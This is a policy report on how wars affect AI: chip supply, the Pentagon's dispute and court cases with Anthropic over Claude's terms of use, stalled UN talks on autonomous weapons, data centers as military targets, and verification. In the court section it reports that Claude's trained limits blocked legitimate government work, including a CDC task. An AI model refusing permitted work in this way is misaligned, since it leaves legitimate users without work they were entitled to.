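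The 2026 war with Iran endangered supplies of helium and natural gas from the Gulf. Before the war, Qatar produced roughly a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use to cool silicon wafers. Helium is harder to stockpile than neon because liquid helium slowly boils away. But AI chips earn so much that their makers can outbid most other buyers, so a shortage would probably hurt those buyers first. Taiwan generates much of its electricity from imported natural gas, about a third of which came from Qatar before the war. Taiwanese law requires gas stocks to cover only about 11 days.

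### A war or blockade over Taiwan

TSMC makes Nvidia's leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. A 2021 study by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association put Taiwan's share of the most advanced processors at 92 percent in 2019. The share is probably lower now because TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona. But in 2025, Nvidia chips from the Arizona factory still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory.

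China claims Taiwan and hasn't ruled out using force. In an invasion, fighting or power cuts could stop the chip factories within days. A blockade would be slower and its effect less certain. Chips are light and valuable enough to leave by plane, so blocking only ships wouldn't stop exports. But the factories need imported fuel and chemicals, and Taiwan would probably run short of natural gas before it lost the ability to export chips.

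If the supply of new chips stopped, most existing chips would keep working. During a 54-day training run on 16,384 chips in 2024, Meta recorded 220 interruptions caused by faulty chips or their memory. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, that rate would mean losing about 9 percent of the chips in a year. The lack of new chips would matter more. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months, or growing 2.3 times a year. The table assumes that the supply of new chips stops completely.

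| Years without new chips | Computing left, compared with the start | Computing expected in peacetime | Share of the expected amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.91 | 2.3 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.83 | 5.3 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 12.2 | 6% |

The real loss would be smaller, since factories in the United States and South Korea would keep producing some chips. Better methods would also let developers do more with the chips they had. If methods kept improving at their past pace, developers could do 2.8 times as much with the same chips after a year. AI would keep improving, though more slowly. Progress in methods might also slow, because researchers need computing power to test them.

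The United States would have the largest stock of chips to fall back on. China would lose the licensed and smuggled chips that come from Taiwan but keep those from its own factories. China's position relative to the United States would therefore improve, though from a very low level. If Huawei now produces 1 percent as much computing as its American competitors, it would have to double its output almost seven times to match what they produce today. China's factories also rely on foreign machines and parts, which a war would make even harder to get.

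Countries with few chips of their own could lose the most in a severe shortage, because the US government might tell American companies to serve the armed forces and domestic customers first. Armies that use AI in small drones would suffer less than frontier laboratories, because drones use simpler chips, which many more factories make.

Published estimates of the cost of a war over Taiwan or a blockade of the island cover whole economies, not AI specifically. In 2022, the research firm Rhodium Group estimated that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, not counting the wider effects of sanctions or a military response. In 2024, Bloomberg Economics put the cost of a war at about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's yearly output, and the cost of a blockade at half that. Its war scenario assumes that the United States joins the fighting and that Taiwan's chip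 supply stops. In that scenario, China's economy shrinks by about 17 percent and America's by about 7 percent, so a Chinese government that cut off Taiwan's chips to catch up in AI would severely damage its own economy.

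## How does war change what governments ask of AI companies?

War makes governments want more AI from commercial companies. It also makes them less willing to accept a supplier's conditions or depend on a foreign supplier. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the American military use its model Claude for two purposes, and the Pentagon began replacing Claude with other companies' models. The military kept its access to advanced AI and gained more control over the terms of use.

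Military demand for commercial technology had been growing for years before Russia invaded Ukraine. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a paper for the British institute Chatham House, cites an estimate that the Pentagon signed contracts worth $53 billion with large technology companies between 2018 and 2022. Military planners then saw in Ukraine how useful commercial technology could be in combat. In July 2025, the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security missions, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025).

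That December, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a secure platform where its staff can use commercial models. It had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026). That is more than half of the Pentagon's 3 million staff. But offices with no connection to war also adopted chatbots in these years, so we can learn little from this number about how much demand war added.

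### The two limits on Claude

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI could pick a target and launch a strike by itself. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every limit and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept these two, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

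Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the two couldn't agree.

The Pentagon held that the government should decide how the military fights, within the law, and that no company should have a veto. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. The Pentagon's lead negotiator, Emil Michael, said that Anthropic had offered in December to consider exceptions to its limits, but only if the Pentagon called in real time to ask. If so, a commander might have had to call the company during an operation.

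Michael's other example was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation. Michael still took the executive's questions as a sign that Anthropic might stop its software from working.

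On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without limits. The California court found these threats hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. The threats are more consistent if Hegseth mainly feared that the military would come to depend on a product it didn't control.

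Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with it. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28. The Pentagon had been making its demand for months by then, so the war can't have caused it, but the war did affect the court case that followed. On April 8, a federal appeals court refused to suspend the designation while Anthropic challenged it. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against court interference in how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict."

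### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on August 27. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| Issue | California court | Appeals court |
| --- | --- | --- |
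| Law | A military procurement law from 2010 | A broader supply chain law from 2018 |
| Who poses a risk | "An adversary" who may "subvert" a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticizing it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | One afterwards was enough |
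| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Lin found little evidence that Anthropic might sabotage Claude. The Pentagon's entire justification was a four-page memo by Michael. The government didn't answer Anthropic's evidence that it couldn't access, change or shut down a model already running on military systems. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, and the memo linked this distrust to the company's statements in the press. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal.

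The appeals court majority held that Anthropic's motives didn't matter, because the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic trains limits into each new version of Claude, and a military that wants up-to-date AI will need new versions. The majority noted that such limits had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. In the incident the government cited in California, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that trained limits can block legitimate government work, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic would let this happen during a war.

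Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" in the 2018 law covered only deliberately deceptive or subversive acts, not a company openly enforcing its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. The trade association CCIA objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increases uncertainty for contractors.

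The best case for the Pentagon rests on the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses, whether or not sabotage is likely. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that Lin gave this uncertainty too little weight. It is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a weaker reason to call the company a security risk. Other developers also train limits into their models, so the majority's reading could let the Pentagon designate almost any of them.

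The two rulings disagree less about the laws than their results suggest, since the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. They disagree more directly about whether the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its speech.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

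### Who lost Claude, and who replaced it

Civilian agencies cut off Claude quickly. Lin found that the departments of the Treasury, State, Energy and Homeland Security, along with four smaller agencies, had issued orders to stop using it. Five others, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had taken steps that she didn't consider final.

The loss was probably brief for many of them. Lin suspended the bans on March 26, and the administration then cleared the way for government employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. In April, news reports said that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so it was apparently adopting Anthropic's technology while the rest of the Pentagon was removing it.

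On March 5, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products by September 1. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On August 31, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). But ChatGPT was approved only for unclassified work, according to Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

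Classified work took longer to move off Anthropic's models. In September, officials expected to finish by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). If they met that date, the replacement took about seven months. The United States was at war with Iran for part of that time, and the targeting system Maven reportedly ran Claude. A military that wants to drop a supplier immediately may still have to use its model until another one passes security tests.

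The effect on private companies went beyond what the government later defended in court. Hegseth's announcement had barred contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. But the Justice Department told Lin that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. By then, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner had switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

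The military could reject Anthropic's limits because it had other suppliers. Hegseth made this point on February 24, when he told Anthropic that many other companies had never raised the same concerns. If only one company had a model good enough for a wartime task, the government would have to accept its terms, do without the model or compel the company to provide it. The Defense Production Act threat suggests that Hegseth was at least considering compulsion.

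### Could defense spending bring more countries into AI?

Bego argues that war and rivalry could weaken American and Chinese dominance of AI by giving other countries a reason to build their own AI and the money to do it. Bego identifies four trends that could have this effect.

- Investment is rising in defense technology and in dual-use AI, which has both civilian and military uses.
- In a trend that Bego calls "patriotic tech," commercial AI companies are working more closely with their own governments' armed forces. This gives those governments more capability but makes other countries wary of relying on the companies.
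- More governments want sovereign AI, even if it costs more or is less mature than what they could buy abroad.
- Investors increasingly doubt that spending on frontier models will pay off. If they cut it, cheaper open models could become more important, and smaller countries could compete by using AI well.

The last trend could also counteract the others. Bego notes that governments may support expensive AI companies for strategic reasons, which would let the current leading companies keep spending longer.

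Defense spending can help a smaller country build an AI industry. An army can be a young company's first large customer, and military projects attract engineers, some of whom later take their skills to civilian companies. Bego's main precedent is Silicon Valley, which grew on Cold War military contracts. Israel is a more recent example. It ranks seventh in one index of national AI industries but only 29th in economic output, and many of its technology workers served in its armed forces. But Israel took decades to build this industry, so a country that starts spending now may wait a long time for similar results.

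AI already has an enormous civilian market, which also weakens the Silicon Valley comparison. Military orders mattered a great deal for early computer chips because they had few civilian buyers. Large American companies invested over $300 billion in data centers and other infrastructure in 2025, according to Bego. Defense startups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion between January and October of that year, less than 3 percent of that amount.

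Government budgets are much larger. The European Union's members spent about €381 billion on defense in 2025, nearly double what they spent a decade earlier. Bego doesn't say how much of this went to AI. If 1 percent did, for example, AI developers would have received about €3.8 billion, which could support many makers of military software but not a company trying to match the best American models.

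### Is Europe catching up?

Bego suggests that the American and Chinese markets are not necessarily the fastest growing. He reports that venture investment in dual-use AI in the EU rose by about 80 percent from 2024 to 2025. But the paper's other figures suggest that American investment grew faster. Investment in defense technology is about three times as high in the United States as in the European NATO countries combined, and the $7.7 billion raised by defense startups in the two regions was more than double the 2024 total. If Europe received a quarter of that money and its share of the funding came from 80 percent growth, American investment must have more than doubled, widening the gap.

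This calculation is rough because its sources don't all count the same companies. The $7.7 billion figure is also uncertain because Bego's footnote cites a report from August 2025, which can't have recorded investments made in September and October.

Funding for individual companies shows a similar gap. In June 2025, the American weapons maker Anduril raised $2.5 billion. Germany's Helsing, which makes AI for drones and other weapons, raised €600 million in the same month, about a quarter as much. In January 2026, the French drone company Harmattan AI, founded less than two years earlier, raised $200 million, and the investment firm DTCP launched a €500 million fund for European defense and security technology. Europe has more money for military AI than it did before 2022, but there is little sign that it is catching up with the United States.

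These companies also build military software rather than frontier models. Bego accounts for this by dividing the AI race into three parts: developing the most advanced systems, spreading AI through the economy and finding new uses for it. Smaller countries have better prospects in the last two. The investment figures support Bego's argument for military uses, but they provide much less evidence about whether defense money will spread AI through the rest of the economy.

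### Does sovereign AI create more builders or closed markets?

Foreign governments have good reasons to worry about depending on American AI. One is the American government's June order to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Another is the Pentagon dispute, which showed how hard that government would press a company for control over its model's terms of use. A foreign army that relies on the same company might wonder whether the American government's wishes would come before its own in a crisis.

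South Korea's program shows how sovereign AI can create more AI developers. In August 2025, the government chose five Korean teams to develop large language models and helped them obtain AI chips. In January 2026, it dropped two teams, including that of the internet company Naver, whose model used a component from Alibaba. The other three published their models' weights, so people in other countries can use them. The program is civilian and would probably have existed without a war, but Bego attributes the close ties between South Korea's government and its technology industry partly to decades of readiness for war with North Korea.

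In Russia, sovereignty has meant a more closed market. Laws and sanctions shield Yandex, and American developers such as OpenAI don't offer their services there. Russian companies get more customers as a result, but those customers have fewer good models to choose from. Russian companies can still build on Chinese open-weight models, as Yandex did.

The two countries differ mainly in whether users can still choose foreign AI. A Korean business can buy a local model or an American one, so the government's program adds to its options. A Russian business has lost options because of both its own government and foreign sanctions. Bego warns that if many countries close their markets, they could end up with incompatible systems. Allies would then find it harder to share software and data in a war, when they would need to most. A government could reduce this risk by requiring domestic AI only for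 its most sensitive work and letting businesses buy whatever works best.

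## Have recent wars led states to agree limits on military AI?

The Pentagon refused to let an AI company decide whether its model could run autonomous weapons. Governments could set such limits by treaty, but recent wars haven't yet led them to do so. In November 2026, after 13 years of talks, they agreed only to draft an "instrument" on autonomous weapons by 2028, and left open whether it would be binding. The wars made the subject more urgent, but there is little evidence that they changed any major military power's position.

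### Gas and submarines

People who expect war to produce limits often point to poison gas. Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, and gas killed roughly 90,000 people during the First World War. In 1925, states signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of gas in war. Italy and Japan later used gas against Ethiopia and China, but the armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War did not use it on the battlefield.

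Use in war can instead make a weapon normal, as happened with submarines. In the First World War, German submarines sank merchant ships without warning, which helped bring the United States into the war. By 1936, the main naval powers, including Germany, had agreed that a submarine must get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. Germany, Britain and the United States broke this rule in the Second World War. The Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated it, but didn't base his sentence on that, partly because the Allies had done the same.

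Since the same war led to both rules, its shock can't explain why only the ban on gas largely held. In *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro attributes the difference mainly to military culture. Armies had never made gas central to their war plans, whereas the German navy saw submarines as the way to defeat Britain. Richard Price's *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) gives more weight to stigma, because states had condemned asphyxiating gas in 1899, before anyone had used it on a large scale. Fear of retaliation also mattered, as both sides had stocks of gas.

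In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth conclude from such cases that a limit is more likely to last if the weapon seems horrible and has little military value, if the rule is clear, if states can check compliance, and if only a few states have to agree.

On most of these conditions, autonomous weapons look more like submarines than gas. They are valuable against an enemy that jams signals, and many countries can build them. It is less clear whether they seem horrible enough to prompt limits. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) quotes Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), who calls letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions "a moral red line." But autonomous drones kill in the same way as piloted ones, so photographs of the dead won't cause the special revulsion that photographs of gas victims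 did.

States can ban a weapon without a war to prompt them, as they did in 1995 with blinding lasers, which no army had yet used widely. War can also weaken an existing ban. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the 1997 treaty against antipersonnel mines, citing the threat from Russia. Kempkey and colleagues list this kind of erosion of norms among five ways smaller wars could add to catastrophic risks from AI.

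### Thirteen years of talks

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* dates their start to 2013, when members asked for informal meetings of experts. A formal expert group followed in 2016. The CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties (2025) recalled that the group's last mandate was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument." The group could therefore propose parts of an agreement but not negotiate one.

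By December 2025, the group had provisionally agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes one as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. A Ukrainian drone that flies to an area and finds its own target would probably meet this definition, but a drone that steers itself toward a target its pilot has picked would not. Maven would not meet it either, as long as a person orders each strike, so a treaty based on this definition could leave out the targeting AI that the United States used in Iran.

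Support for formal negotiations grew as the group's mandate neared its end. The UN General Assembly asked CCW members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations." According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a campaign for a treaty, 42 states said in September 2025 that they were ready to start negotiating. On October 22, 2026, 50 states called for a strict negotiating mandate. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian article, reports that Ireland led these states and proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft treaty due the same year.

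### The night of November 21

CCW members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. When they met in Geneva on November 16, Russia objected to the agenda. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States then proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines. By midweek, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favor of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

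The text became weaker as the majority tried to win over Russia and the United States. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the changes. On Friday afternoon, the draft called for negotiations on a "framework protocol," which would have been a treaty. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday, it proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions," without saying whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its delegates said they had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate," and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but other accounts of the outcome agree.

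Under the final decision, experts will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and report back in 2028. This goes slightly further than the old mandate, which required only elements of an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could take a more pessimistic view, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2026. Russia and the United States can each still veto whatever the experts write.

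Opponents of a treaty hold different views. Some argue that existing law is sufficient, and the United States largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls. Diplomats told the Guardian that the American delegates had sought consensus, while Russia was stalling. Two EU diplomats said Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel were also resisting binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and nonbinding parts, although it had joined the call for a strict mandate a month earlier.

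Seven countries had led the push for a treaty within a year: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Several of them softened their position in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. They could instead negotiate outside the CCW, as other governments did for the 1997 mine treaty. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties against cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, thinks 15 months would be enough. But a treaty without Russia, the United States or Israel would leave out some of the armies most likely to use these weapons.

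Even a treaty that every state joined wouldn't directly stop armed groups from acquiring autonomous weapons. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that these weapons are easy to buy or even build, unlike nuclear weapons. A treaty could still slow their spread if it required members to control exports, but much of the software and many of the parts are also sold for civilian use.

### Did the wars change any state's position?

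The United States changed its position, though probably not because of a war. In 2023, the Biden administration issued a declaration on responsible military AI, and dozens of allies signed it. In February 2026, the Trump administration declined to sign a similar document at an international summit. China also declined, and only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026, *AI Policies for Defense and Security*). The summit took place four years into the full-scale war in Ukraine and three weeks before the United States attacked Iran, so the change of president explains the timing better than either war does.

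Russia's tactics weren't new either. Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that Russia forced the CCW's annual meeting in November 2024 to continue informally because it objected to observers, and that it had tried to keep campaigners out of earlier meetings. The war in Ukraine gives Russia a reason to protect its drone program, but Russia would probably have resisted a treaty even without the war.

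Ukraine's position is more surprising because it depends on increasingly autonomous drones. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), Ukraine, China and Iran were among the states that expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to accept one. These statements carried little risk while Russia was certain to block a treaty. If Ukraine stopped developing drones that choose their own targets, or offered to stop if Russia did, that would be much stronger evidence that it wants limits.

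International support for limits on autonomous weapons hasn't clearly grown during the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. In the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, 164 states voted for a resolution on these weapons in 2023, and 156 voted for another in 2025. The two texts differed, so the small drop may not reflect a loss of support, but widespread alarm over the wars should have produced a rise.

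Delegates used the wars in their arguments. Brazil's delegate said in Geneva that these weapons "are already in use." *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), a report for the Norwegian Refugee Council, cites at least one documented case in which a drone apparently selected a target without human oversight. Such cases make a treaty more urgent for countries that want one, but they also show armies that might have to fight under jamming what capability they would lose by agreeing to limits. The Pentagon began setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, a month before the talks.

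### When is a data center a lawful target?

International law already limits some of the attacks that could hold back AI. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, allows armies to attack only military objectives. Civilian infrastructure qualifies only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage (Schmitt, 2026, *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*).

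A data center that runs an army's targeting software can meet this test even if most of its customers are shops and banks, because the test sets no minimum share of military use. But if the army can switch to another site within minutes, destroying the building may bring little advantage. A center that might someday train a military model is a doubtful target because the advantage has to be definite. Setting back a rival's AI industry wouldn't be enough on its own. The United States takes a broader view than most states and also accepts some attacks on industries that sustain a war effort, such as oil exports.

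Even if the center is a lawful target, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian deaths, injuries and damage that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Lawyers judge this by what the commander could reasonably have expected, not by how the attack turned out. The attacker must also take feasible precautions, such as striking at night, when fewer technicians are at work, or cutting only the military's connection if that would achieve the same result.

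It is hard to say how much a cloud outage counts in this calculation. A delayed taxi counts for little or nothing. If patients die because hospitals lose their records, many lawyers would count those deaths, provided the attacker could have foreseen them. Lost data is more disputed. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts didn't consider data an "object" that the law protects from damage. The ICRC argues that civilian files shouldn't lose protection just because they are digital. If the majority is right, the customer data that Amazon and Yandex could not restore might count for nothing by itself.

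*Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) identifies four major legal questions raised by the Russian and Ukrainian strikes of 2026. Russia said its targets processed intelligence for Ukraine's forces, which would be relevant if true. Kyiv instead described its strikes as retaliation, but the Protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so Ukraine would need to show that each site served Russia's military. Iran's claim that Amazon supports the American military also wouldn't be enough unless the buildings Iran hit did so. McAvoy and colleagues list counterattacks on infrastructure and overly broad ideas of what counts as a military objective among the causes of civilian harm in current wars.

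The defender must also do what it feasibly can to keep military targets away from civilians. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) point out in *Data Centers at War* that the choice of where to put data centers in peacetime may determine how much danger civilians face later. Running military work in separate buildings could reduce that danger. It would make the civilian buildings unlawful targets, but would also show the enemy which buildings to attack. Cloud companies would lose some of the savings they get from sharing servers among customers.

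Proposals for special protection are much narrower. The ICRC has been developing a digital emblem, a marker that would show hackers that a computer belongs to a hospital or a humanitarian organization. It could help against cyberattacks but not missiles, which can't destroy one rack of servers without hitting the next. Additional Protocol I gives dams and nuclear power stations extra protection because attacking them could release floods or radiation. States could extend similar protection to data centers that hold no military data, but an enemy would have to trust that the army hadn't moved its files there.

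### Which limits could inspectors check?

A ban on autonomous weapons would raise the same problem of trust. The Geneva Protocol had no inspectors, but soldiers who came under gas attack knew it, and their army could retaliate. A drone's wreckage doesn't show whether the drone or a pilot chose the target. Autonomous and piloted drones might be the same model with a different software setting, which a technician could change after an inspector left. States also don't want to show an enemy their code, because it could reveal how to deceive the weapon.

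| Limit | What inspectors could check | How a state could cheat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person must approve each strike | Sealed records of attacks | Leave some attacks out, or fake the approval |
| No autonomous weapons above a certain size or range | Factories, tests and stocks | Hide some weapons, or add the software later |
| No AI training above a set amount of computing | Chips, electricity use and training records | Use undeclared chips |
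| Only people may decide to launch nuclear weapons | Very little | Change the procedure in secret |

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a way to check the first limit in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). An army would record what the operator saw and ordered in each attack, then give a treaty organization a hash, a short code computed from the record. The hash reveals nothing about the attack, but changing the record would produce a different hash. If inspectors later asked for the record, an army that had hit a school couldn't give them a rewritten account without being detected. It could still falsify the record before computing the hash, and an army that loses thousands of cheap drones a week might find the record-keeping too burdensome.

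Large training runs are easier to check because they need so many chips. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips occasionally save a trace of the model they are training. The developer would then explain how it trained the model, and inspectors would rerun small parts of the training to see whether the results matched the traces. They would also have to track chip sales so that nobody could build a large cluster in secret. Smugglers have brought hundreds of thousands of chips into China, which suggests that tracking would be difficult, though China's government would have a reason to help if it had joined the treaty.

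In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States said Trump and Xi discussed human control of autonomous weapons during the week of the Geneva talks, but it still refused a binding treaty. The nuclear promise may hold without inspections because neither leader has much to gain from handing that decision to a machine. But a general whose drones keep losing their signal has much to gain from letting them choose their own targets. Limiting computing power wouldn't prevent this, because such drones need very little of it.
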